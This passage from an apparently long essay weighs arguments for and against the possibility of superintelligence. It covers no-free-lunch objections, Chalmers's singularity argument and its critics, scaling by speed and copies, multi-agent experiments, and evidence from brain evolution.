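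These limits apply to people too, and there is no known reason they would stop progress near the human level, although on some tasks no system could do much better than people already do. One reader of Hoel's essay compared intelligence to speed, noting that machines can travel far faster than any person can run even though the speed of light sets a maximum.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

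Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is worse than people at many other things. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind that are better than people in some ways and worse in others.

He is probably right that no single number captures intelligence, but superintelligence doesn't require one. An athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of a decathlon is better at the decathlon no matter how the judges award points. An AI that greatly outperformed people in virtually every domain would likewise be superintelligent no matter how anyone weighted the domains. If comparisons across many dimensions were meaningless, "human-level AI" would be meaningless too.

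Kelly's better argument is that no single system could be superior in every dimension, because engineering involves trade-offs. He compares AI with industrial machines, which together exceed every human physical ability, although no single machine beats an average person at everything. This is a claim about what can be built, and it needs evidence that the trade-offs become severe near the human level. Kelly also argues that every dimension of intelligence must be finite and asks why people could not already be at the maximum. But a finite maximum could be far above the human level, and he says that machines have already passed people in arithmetic and memory.

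Kelly also argues that very human-like thought would need something very like human brain tissue. His reason is that any general-purpose computer can in theory carry out any computation, but only with enough time and memory. If he is right, engineers might never make an affordable electronic copy of a human mind. They could still make a machine that thinks differently and performs better, much as he says aircraft fly differently from birds.

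### No free lunch

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence." He cited the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. The theorems show that all methods of solving a problem do equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some must do worse on others.

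For example, suppose every sequence of three coin tosses is equally likely. Two sequences start with two heads, and the third toss is a head in one and a tail in the other, so after two heads, predicting "head" is no better than predicting "tail". The same is true after any other start. In such a world nobody could learn from experience, and a genius would predict no better than someone guessing at random.

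In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's main point is that the real world has patterns. Laplace's rule, a simple prediction method, estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn how biased a coin is, but if heads and tails alternate, it can't detect that. A person notices at once, and so predicts well in more kinds of situation. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the real world.

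This reply seems decisive against the theorem as an argument about AI. If the theorem ruled out machines that are generally more capable than people, it would also rule out people being generally more capable than lizards. It would rule out human-level AI too, since no machine could do better overall than random guessing.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses the theorems because nobody needs a mind that does well in every possible environment, but suggests that generality might be very hard to achieve for some other reason. Hoel argues that adapting a brain or an AI system to one task makes it worse at others. He compares superintelligence to a "superorganism" that is hardier than a tardigrade, hunts better than a pack of orcas and multiplies faster than bacteria. He thinks both can be defined but could never exist.

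Such trade-offs matter only for a design that is already so good that improving one ability must harm another, and there is no evidence that the human brain is at that point. Superintelligence also only has to greatly outperform people, not every specialized program. Software is more flexible than a body, since an AI system can use a chess program for chess and a calculator for arithmetic, while an animal cannot use another species' body. People have already escaped many biological trade-offs by making tools that let them survive in Antarctica, underwater and on the Moon.

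Hoel originally supported his principle by citing the difficulty AI systems had in moving from one task to another. He has since added that single systems now do well at many tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. His principle would therefore have to allow one system to match people broadly but prevent it from going far beyond them, and he gives no reason why the trade-offs should begin at that point.

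### People as universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that any mind could. He bases this on an analogy with computers. A simple calculator can do only a few things, but a computer above a certain threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that human creativity passed a similar threshold, making people "universal explainers". On this view, a machine could still think faster or remember more than people do.

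This would not rule out human-level AI, which Deutsch argues must be possible because a computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain. It also would not rule out speed superintelligence. A machine that did a thousand years of intellectual work in a day would be far more capable than any person, even if people could eventually understand everything it discovered.

Deutsch's argument mainly challenges quality superintelligence, but even there it leaves out efficiency. Two computers that can both sort any list may still differ enormously in efficiency because of their methods alone. For a billion items, bubble sort can need about 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, while merge sort needs about 3 × 10¹⁰, or some 17 million times fewer. Similarly, one mind might find good explanations with far less trial and error than another.

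Deutsch could reply that people can learn better methods, and Chollet has argued that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from tools such as notebooks and computers. But a person has to read a notebook a little at a time and combine its contents in a small working memory. The claim that people are universal explainers is also hard to test, because if some explanations were beyond everyone, people could hardly give an example of one.

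### Whether computers can model minds

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that neither human-level AI nor superintelligence is possible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that human intelligence depends on the brain and body as a complex system, one that keeps changing, interacts constantly with its surroundings and does not settle into stable patterns. They claim that nobody can write equations that predict such a system's behavior well enough, and that examples of its past behavior will never fully represent its future behavior. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, they conclude that it can never have human-level intelligence.

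If they are right, no software could reach the human level, let alone go far beyond it. The mathematician Roger Penrose suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. This would rule out human-level AI only if human performance also depended on that physics.

Contrary to Landgrebe and Smith, building something intelligent may not require a model of human intelligence. Evolution produced brains without one. AI developers train a system on examples and on the results of its own actions, rather than writing equations for conversation, and often cannot explain how it does what it has learned to do. Even a simulation of a brain would not have to predict what a particular person will do next, just as a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting the date of a real one.

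Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim in the title of their 2019 paper, *There is no general AI: Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a person and an AI system, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably ask for a longer and more demanding test. Their argument about unfamiliar situations also fits the weakness of current AI at open-ended work. But people also learn from limited experience and still cope with much that is new, so limited experience alone cannot make general intelligence impossible.

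## Whether a method that reaches human level can be carried further

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the best-known argument that AI could go from human level to far beyond it. It develops an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Chalmers separated this reasoning into premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

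Chalmers defined "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his version of superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This is a higher bar than Bostrom's definition sets. The argument runs as follows:

- Equivalence premise: there will be AI.
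- Extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+.
- Amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++.
- Conclusion: there will be AI++.

Chalmers expected AI within centuries and each later step within decades, unless a "defeater" intervened. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He noted that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. Either way, a permanent shortage would make superintelligence unachievable.

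### What makes a method extendible

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of building intelligent systems that designers can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. He argued that human-level AI will come from such a method, that designers will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will produce AI+. He pointed out that the last two steps follow from the definition, so the main question is whether the method that produces human-level AI is extendible.

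The definition may establish slightly less than he thought. A method could take a system from the level of an average person to a little above it and then produce no further improvement. That method would have produced a more intelligent system, but not one more intelligent than every human.

Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't obviously be extended to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one example, since parents can't have more intelligent children just by getting better at reproducing, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once an emulation behaves like the original brain, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thought an emulation could still help in other ways, since researchers could run it on faster hardware, run many copies at once, modify it, or experiment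 on it to learn how thinking works. They would still need some other method to get the rest of the way to far greater intelligence.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested another case. Suppose people trained a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". This reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet few people would expect the explosion. Ordinary teacher training may never produce a superteacher, and pupils' brains limit what even a perfect teacher could achieve. Anyone who accepts Good's argument must therefore explain why designing AI is different from teaching.

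AI designers can change the learning system itself as well as its training. Chalmers expected that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution could all be extended beyond human level. Nearly every program has room for improvement, and designers who had reached human level by machine learning could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

The AI of 2026 came from machine learning. In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Since then developers have repeatedly made more capable systems by training larger models on more data with more computing power, and by adding new stages of training. These gains are good evidence that machine learning could be extended to roughly human level.

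A method that reaches human level could still stop there. Chalmers considered whether people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or whether designers' abilities happen to run out just at human level. He found neither very plausible, because each would be a coincidence. A more specific worry about today's systems is that they learn largely from what people have written.

Another possibility is that the human level is a local maximum, where every small change makes a system worse even though much better designs exist. Designers who only made small improvements could get stuck there. Chalmers replied that intelligent systems can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there is usually some way to improve, and that designers can also "leap" to a very different design that looks promising. Evolution can't do this, because it has to work through small changes to existing animals.

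### The proportionality thesis

Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes many steps, so Chalmers needed a reason to think the steps would continue. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by some amount δ, and each system can design another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, then enough steps will lead to AI++. This assumes the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

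A lot depends on whether this is true. Suppose for illustration that intelligence has a simple numerical scale and that each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the newest system would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. Each system would still be more intelligent than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

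Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, although he thought that a decision not to build the systems was more likely to prevent superintelligence. He also pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of AI system, over the number of steps that AI++ requires.

Chalmers also restated the argument for people who doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence. They can replace it with a specific ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. If good programmers can write programs that program even better, this ability could keep growing. Other abilities might not improve along with it, a possibility he called a "correlation obstacle". Something like this is visible in 2026, as the judgment of AI systems lags behind their programming ability.

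### Objections to the argument

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York and wrote a scathing account, published on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He complained that Chalmers stated each premise without supporting it and left it to everyone else to prove him wrong. He also objected that the exception for defeaters reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

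Chalmers answers much of Pigliucci's criticism in his published article. He defines AI, AI+ and AI++ and gives an argument for each premise. He also counts something as a defeater only if it stops systems from using an ability they already have, so not everything that would prevent superintelligence qualifies. But Pigliucci's complaint about missing reasons still partly applies to the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers defends in only a few sentences.

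The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 responses to the article, and Chalmers answered them in 2012 in a second article, *The Singularity*. By his count, about seven of the responses rejected the idea outright, but only three of those discussed his premises in detail.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote one of the three, and pointed out that a series of improvements reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. He added that nobody can extend a method forever. Chalmers replied that his own argument assumes steps of at least δ, which excludes such a series. He also said that the original method only has to get as far as AI+, because more intelligent systems would find new methods. The reply about δ is logically correct, but it doesn't show that every system could design one better by that amount. Chalmers accepted that this was the important question.

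The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI could never produce AI++, because an ordinary computer can't create a machine that solves problems no ordinary computer can solve. Chalmers answered that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. The brains of mice, average people and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence, yet as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer could in principle do whatever any of them does.

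Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, claimed that nobody could design something more intelligent than people without completely understanding the human mind. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution don't require that understanding. The last decade of machine learning is evidence for his view.

The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite objection, that the conclusion was too weak to matter because human intelligence is already rising. Average IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

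Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 responses focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the argument largely depended on it. Thorstad (2024) took up the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* and called Chalmers's main support for it the "observational argument". Chalmers had written that small differences in people's ability to design things seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

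Thorstad's main objection is that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing. Early researchers in a field can often make rapid progress because the easiest discoveries are still available. Even if the thesis held in Turing's day, it might fail after many rounds of improvement, and the argument works only if it keeps holding.

He also objected that Chalmers confused intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. It also isn't clear that Turing's design ability was only slightly above average, and his machines could not design anything. So the example doesn't show that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately better designer.

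These objections seem right. AI systems now help to design their successors, which is better evidence than the example of Turing. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, largely because of AI, and this is the kind of feedback Chalmers had in mind. But the estimate too describes a single moment, and it measures the speed of progress, not how much better each system is at design than the one before.

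Thorstad argued against rapid growth, and superintelligence could still be achievable even if the proportionality thesis is false. Shrinking gains can add up to a large total if they don't shrink too fast, and people can keep contributing ideas. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to recent skeptics, including Thorstad, with philosophical arguments and evidence about progress in machine learning, but concludes only that the hypothesis of rapid growth deserves serious attention.

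### Running the same system faster and in more copies

Developers can extend any AI system without discovering anything new about intelligence, by running it on faster computers and by running more copies of it. This works even for a brain emulation, though it is unclear whether one can be extended in other ways.

In 2010 Chalmers stipulated that speed alone did not count as intelligence. In 2012 he allowed that speed and numbers together might produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He wrote that such a being, if not as far above people as people are above mice, was at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

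To do five years' work in one second, hundreds of emulated geniuses would have to run about 158 million times faster than people, since five years contain about that many seconds. At ten thousand times human speed they would need 4.4 hours, which would still be extraordinarily fast. But these figures count only the time spent thinking. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. If a tenth of the five years were spent on building and testing that thinking couldn't speed up, the project would still take at least six months.

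Genewein and colleagues argue that developers could go further by running many more copies of an AI system. If effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year, after ten years developers could run about ten billion copies for each one they can run today, more than the number of people on Earth. Even if investment stopped rising, better hardware and algorithms would make a given system about a million times cheaper to run after ten years. But more advanced systems might each need more computing power, which could use up much of this gain.

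The study concludes that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than at first, would be hard to describe as anything less than superintelligence, even if no single system exceeded the human level. One obstacle it considers is that systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. That might keep each system near the human level, but a large group of them could still go far beyond it. On this view, the main uncertainty is whether developers can keep increasing effective compute for long enough.

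### The penalty for parallel work

A million workers rarely produce a million times as much as one. They duplicate one another's work, wait for one another's results, and spend time communicating. Economists who model research often represent this with an exponent, λ (lambda), so that the output of *N* workers is

output = *N*^λ × the output of one worker.

If λ is 1, there is no penalty and doubling the number of workers doubles the output, while if λ is 0, extra workers add nothing. With an illustrative λ of 0.4, a million copies would produce (10⁶)^0.4 = 10^2.4, or about 250 times as much as one. Doubling the output would take between five and six times as many copies. The table gives the output of different numbers of copies, as a multiple of the output of one.

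| λ | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies | 1 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 4,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 63,000 | 16 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The results are extremely sensitive to λ, and nobody has measured it for millions of human-level AI systems. It probably also varies by type of work. Checking a million separate programs for errors would have a λ close to 1, while writing a single short poem would have one close to 0.

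Higher speed avoids this penalty. Suppose again that λ is 0.4 and that a developer has enough computing power for a million copies at normal speed. Together, those copies would produce about 250 times as much as one copy. If the developer could instead run a thousand copies a thousand times faster, they would produce about 16,000 times as much. Hardware limits this trade, because a program whose steps depend on one another can't run faster just by using more chips.

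The same penalty applies to people working in groups. If λ is 0.4, ten thousand experts produce only about 40 times as much as one. A million copies of a system as good as those experts would produce about six times as much as the whole group. To meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, a system must outperform such a group in at most about a tenth of the time. Even matching the group that quickly would take about three million copies at human speed, or ten thousand copies at ten times human speed. Neither number is implausible if effective compute keeps growing. But the calculation assumes that each copy is as good as an expert, whereas DeepMind defines human-level AI by the median person.

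### Identical copies

A group of people is useful partly because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if 101 copies of an AI system with the same 60% accuracy always agree, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

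Real copies fall between these extremes, because developers can give them different instructions and their answers vary somewhat by chance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, from a small trial, how many members of a group of AI agents contribute independent evidence. The estimate includes an exponent that works much like λ. More agents won't help if this exponent is near zero, but they still add something if it is higher.

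*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding agents, whether they are alike or different. The gains lasted longer when the agents were different, but variety helped reliably only when it came from different correct ways of reasoning.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much copies of a single language model can gain from working together. But the copies need not stay identical. Developers could give one copy the equivalent of many lifetimes of experience in a specialty and then make thousands of copies of that specialist, whereas a human organization has to train each specialist separately.

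### Tasks that cannot be divided

Some work has to happen in order. *SquidAgent* (2026) proposes that a group of AI agents should split a job only when that takes less time than giving it to one agent. One agent needs the sum of the times for all the parts. Several agents working in parallel need as long as the slowest part takes, plus the time they lose repeating each other's exploration and combining their results. If a job has three parts that take ten minutes each and one that takes thirty, a single agent needs an hour. Four agents save time only if coordination takes less than thirty minutes, and no number of agents can finish in under thirty minutes unless the longest part can be divided.

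*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tests whether a model does better at competitive programming by repeatedly checking and improving one solution or by making independent attempts in parallel. When both methods used the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, improving one solution scored higher at every budget, with about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. Parallel attempts mainly saved time. The best results came from combining the two methods, with up to sixteen parallel lines of work and sixteen rounds of checking and improvement in each.

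This suggests that faster systems would be more useful than additional ones for such problems, but only if the systems can use the extra thinking time well. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning task on which a single agent gained little from extra time. Its average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, the same total time as one agent working for twelve, did about five points better. Running the single agent twice as fast would have helped little, because it had nearly stopped making progress.

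### Problems that ordinary minds may never solve

The hardest objection to the idea that many copies of a human-level AI could together be superintelligent is that some problems may need an idea that no ordinary mind would have. More copies would then only produce more failed attempts. A group can still solve such problems if at least one member occasionally has an exceptionally good idea and the others can recognize it.

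Wang and colleagues worked out how much this helps when a computer can score every attempt. Suppose that five attempts score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One attempt chosen at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1 on average, and the best of all five scores 9. For large numbers of attempts whose scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is about

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*),

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary), and *N* is the number of attempts. The best of a hundred is about 3.0 standard deviations above average, the best of a million 5.3 and the best of a billion 6.4. So a thousand times as many copies, from a million to a billion, adds little more than one standard deviation. If σ is zero, because every copy fails in the same way, extra copies add nothing.

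Agents that work together can do better than this, because one can build on what another has found. Wang and colleagues gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, twelve long tasks, including writing fast code for graphics chips and finding ways to break into a web browser. Agents worked for twelve hours, either alone or in teams whose members could post notes on a shared forum. Teams had the largest advantage in writing a difficult mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check. The best of a hundred agents working alone scored 19 out of 100 on this task, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8.

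A large enough group of weaker systems can sometimes solve more than a few stronger ones can. On that proof, one agent based on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, beat one team of ten small agents. But eight such teams, which together cost as much as five of the stronger agents, scored 52.0 points against the five agents' 47.9. At equal cost, the teams won on four of the eight tasks for which the researchers made this comparison.

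There seems to be a minimum ability below which grouping agents doesn't help. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares four arrangements, from a single agent to a system of seven, on command-line tasks. The larger systems were more accurate only when the underlying model was capable enough. Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that a group needs a sufficiently capable model. Adding agents therefore can't always make up for a lack of ability. This supports the worry that some problems are out of reach for any number of human-level minds, though it can't show which problems those are.

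### How large groups of AI agents can grow

As of 2026, groups of AI agents do not improve steadily as they grow. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried single large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Adding more independent agents and keeping the best result also helped little, since 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the gain that 100 did. The best use of 100 agents was usually to divide them into ten teams of ten and keep the best team's result. On the four tasks, this beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

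Li studied groups built from a single model and found that the best number of agents depends on the task, and that coordination itself can make larger groups perform worse. In the comparison of systems with up to seven agents, performance peaked at an intermediate level of complexity. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents, and likewise reports that the wrong kind of coordination for a task lowers performance. More capable models did better under every form of organization.

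Genewein and colleagues expect very large groups of AIs to coordinate better than human organizations can, partly because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee and would need fewer layers of management. But Wang and colleagues found that teams of current AI agents generally did worse when one agent assigned the work than when all members were equal.

These experiments are weak evidence about a million human-level systems. The groups had at most about a hundred members and worked for hours, not years. They also lacked the specialized training and long-established ways of working that let thousands of people cooperate in a company or a field of research. Human groups have these problems too, yet large organizations still achieve things that small ones can't. The failure of a team of 100 today therefore doesn't show that larger groups will never be useful, but it is a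 reason not to assume that a million copies would organize themselves well.

Most of the successes also came on tasks where a computer could score each attempt. If nobody can tell which of a million proposals is best, generating them achieves little. The case for superintelligence through speed and copies is therefore strongest for work that people can divide and check. Speed and copies help less with problems that depend on judgment or one difficult idea, where the individual systems would probably have to improve. Copies could still help indirectly by doing research on better AI systems.

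## What the pace of evolution suggests

The difficulty of improving intelligence matters if individual AI systems have to become more intelligent, and not only faster or more numerous. Natural selection is the only process that has raised intelligence to the human level without an intelligent designer. Fossils and genes show roughly how long this took, but people draw opposite conclusions from the dates.

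### The timeline

Every living thing on Earth descends from a common ancestor that probably lived about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion), when the planet was a few hundred million years old. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, takes this date from molecular clocks, which estimate an ancestor's age from the genetic differences among its descendants. Rocks contain abundant signs of life from 3.5 billion years ago onward, and more doubtful ones from 3.7 to 3.8 billion years ago.

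Nervous systems came much later. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (2026) says the first ones probably appeared shortly before 539 million years ago, but *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026) traces them to the common ancestor of jellyfish and most other animals, which lived more than 650 million years ago. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, and the oldest known fossils of modern humans are about 300,000 years old.

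| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the common ancestor of all life |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor of all life | 4.2 billion | 100% |
| First nervous systems | about 600 million | 14% |
| Split between humans and chimpanzees | 6 to 7 million | 0.15% |
| Oldest known modern humans | 300,000 | 0.007% |

### The skeptical reading

A skeptic can treat the whole four billion years as the price of human-level intelligence:

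- Human-level intelligence took about four billion years to evolve.
- The time it took shows how much effort intelligence requires.
- Going far beyond the human level would take at least a comparable effort.
- So designers probably can't afford to do it.

The weakest step is the inference from time to effort. For about 3.6 billion of those years there were no nervous systems, and selection was improving other things, such as how microbes get energy from sunlight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that engineers can skip most of this work. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry of living cells to build an intelligent machine.

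Even after brains appeared, selection favored intelligence only when it helped animals leave more descendants. Much of the selection on any species concerns other traits, such as resistance to parasites, which also keep evolving. Chance may also explain part of the time intelligence took to evolve, if a few early steps were very improbable.

The argument also relies on the assumption that the effort needed to reach the human level is a guide to the effort needed for the next step. A company might need ten years to build its first car and only one more to build a faster one, or the faster car might take more effort than everything the company has done so far. We can't tell from the total effort alone which case applies to intelligence, so it is more useful to look at whether progress was slowing down as our ancestors approached the human level.

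### The optimistic reading

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the best-known argument that it was not. It starts from the last stretch of the timeline:

- Six or seven million years ago our ancestors were apes, with brains about the size of a chimpanzee's.
- Since then their brains have roughly tripled in size, and their ability to think has increased enormously.
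- If intelligence became much harder to improve near the human level, progress should have slowed along the way, and it did not.
- So there is probably no wall close to the human level.

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimeters and a human brain about 1,350, a little more than three times as much. Yudkowsky rounds the ratio to four. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took 1.8 million. He concedes that choosing these fossils as markers is arbitrary, but brain size seems to have grown at a steady or slightly rising rate over the whole period.

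This growth required a lot of energy, because the brain uses about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with 19%. If more thinking were of little further use, the brain should shrink and free the saved energy for other uses, such as the immune system. Human ancestors' brains instead grew as they improved, which suggests that additional thinking remained useful enough to justify the energy it used.

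A skeptic could answer that selection for intelligence became far stronger over this period, so that a huge effort produced each small gain. Yudkowsky replies with two standard formulas from population genetics. If a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, in a population of *N*, then

chance that it spreads to everyone ≈ 2*s*

generations it needs to spread ≈ 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*.

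In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, which takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06% and the time rises to more than two million years. So if improvements to the brain had begun to offer almost no advantage, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

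Yudkowsky acknowledges a way around this reply. A tiny gain in intelligence could bring a large gain in offspring if, for example, everyone competed for the cleverest mate. The formulas concern offspring, so they can't show how much each mutation raised intelligence.

He also argues that if intelligence became steadily harder to improve, other species should have had time to catch up. Millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest, whereas humans think far better than any other animal. This is weaker evidence, because the leading species may have eliminated its rivals. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread across Europe.

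The evolutionary record is evidence against a common objection to superintelligence, that steady gains in intelligence always need exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors became human with about three times as much brain, not a hundred times. Most of the improvement probably came from better organization. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger ape brain had been enough, the change should have taken much less time.

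### How much of the difference is culture

The main objection to the optimistic reading is that it credits individual brains with what culture achieved. Landing on the Moon sets people apart from chimpanzees, but no single person could have worked out how to do it. The knowledge came from billions of people who could talk, write and build on one another's discoveries. People with brains like ours lived for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed, so a human brain without accumulated knowledge achieves much less than the Moon landing suggests.

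On this view, our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to pass on knowledge reliably. That could happen only once, so a brain three times larger than ours would not produce another jump of the same size.

Yudkowsky sets out this objection at length and replies that culture also depends on what each brain can learn. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Experiments support the general point. In the twentieth century, several researchers raised chimpanzees in human homes or tried to teach them sign language. The animals learned some signs but came nowhere near human language, despite their access to human culture.

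He also doubts that people are far past the threshold. Human speech and writing pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, while AI systems could copy whole skills exactly. Better sharing might still bring smaller gains than the first ability to share did. A thousand individuals who share 1% of what they know could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share 1%. However, the printing press only improved on existing ways of sharing knowledge, and progress was much faster in the centuries after it than after the invention of writing.

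The objection is strong. If culture made most of the difference, individual minds improved less in the last few million years than human achievements suggest. The fossil record would then offer less support for quality superintelligence. It would offer more support for collective superintelligence, because developers could extend culture by giving many AI systems better ways to share what they learn.

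### Why brains stopped growing

The optimistic reading covers progress only up to the human level. If there were a barrier just above that level, brains would have grown steadily and then stopped growing. They did stop, since the oldest known modern humans already had brains about as large as ours. Whether this is evidence of a barrier depends on why they stopped growing.

Birth is one possible limit on brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis. That would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a person would be superintelligent. But Yudkowsky doubts that people are right at this limit, since many babies with larger-than-average heads are born safely and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent human evolution.

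A brain that uses a fifth of the body's energy is also a serious burden for an animal that is often short of food, and a larger brain would be a greater burden.

Large brains also go with a long childhood, in which parents feed children who can't yet support themselves. Econlib (2005) recounts the economist Arthur Robson's argument that human parents could never recover this investment if people died as young as chimpanzees do. Suppose 5% of children die each year. About 60% survive a childhood of ten years, but only 36% survive one of twenty. If 2% die each year, 82% survive ten years and 67% survive twenty, so about half as many children die during the longer childhood. Brains could therefore grow larger only as death rates fell.

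Finally, being more intelligent does not reliably lead to more children. John von Neumann, by many accounts the most brilliant scientist of the twentieth century, had one child. Someone already clever enough to find food and keep friends may gain few descendants from being able to do advanced mathematics.

All of these explanations concern the burdens a larger brain places on an animal or its effect on the number of offspring. None of them implies that a larger or better brain would not think better. AI systems are not limited by birth or food, and developers can copy a trained system so that each new one does not have to learn from the beginning. Developers also select directly for ability.

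Size itself might still bring little benefit. Among people, brain size and measured IQ correlate at about 0.3, so size accounts for roughly 9% of the variance in IQ, and childhood nutrition may explain some of that. Von Neumann did not need a brain twice the normal size. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent, so that much extra size isn't enough either. But a participant in an Econlib discussion argued that a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range, so human variation can't show what it could do.

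### Whether culture ended selection for intelligence

The writer James Miles (2024), in *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets*, gives a different reason why brains stopped, and concludes that evolution can never go higher on any planet. His argument has four steps:

- Among most social animals, cleverer individuals are better at cheating, which breaks up large groups. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. This keeps intelligence low.
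- Human ancestors escaped when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which can hold together groups of thousands or millions.
- From then on, culture and not genes determined how people behaved, so natural selection had nothing left to act on.
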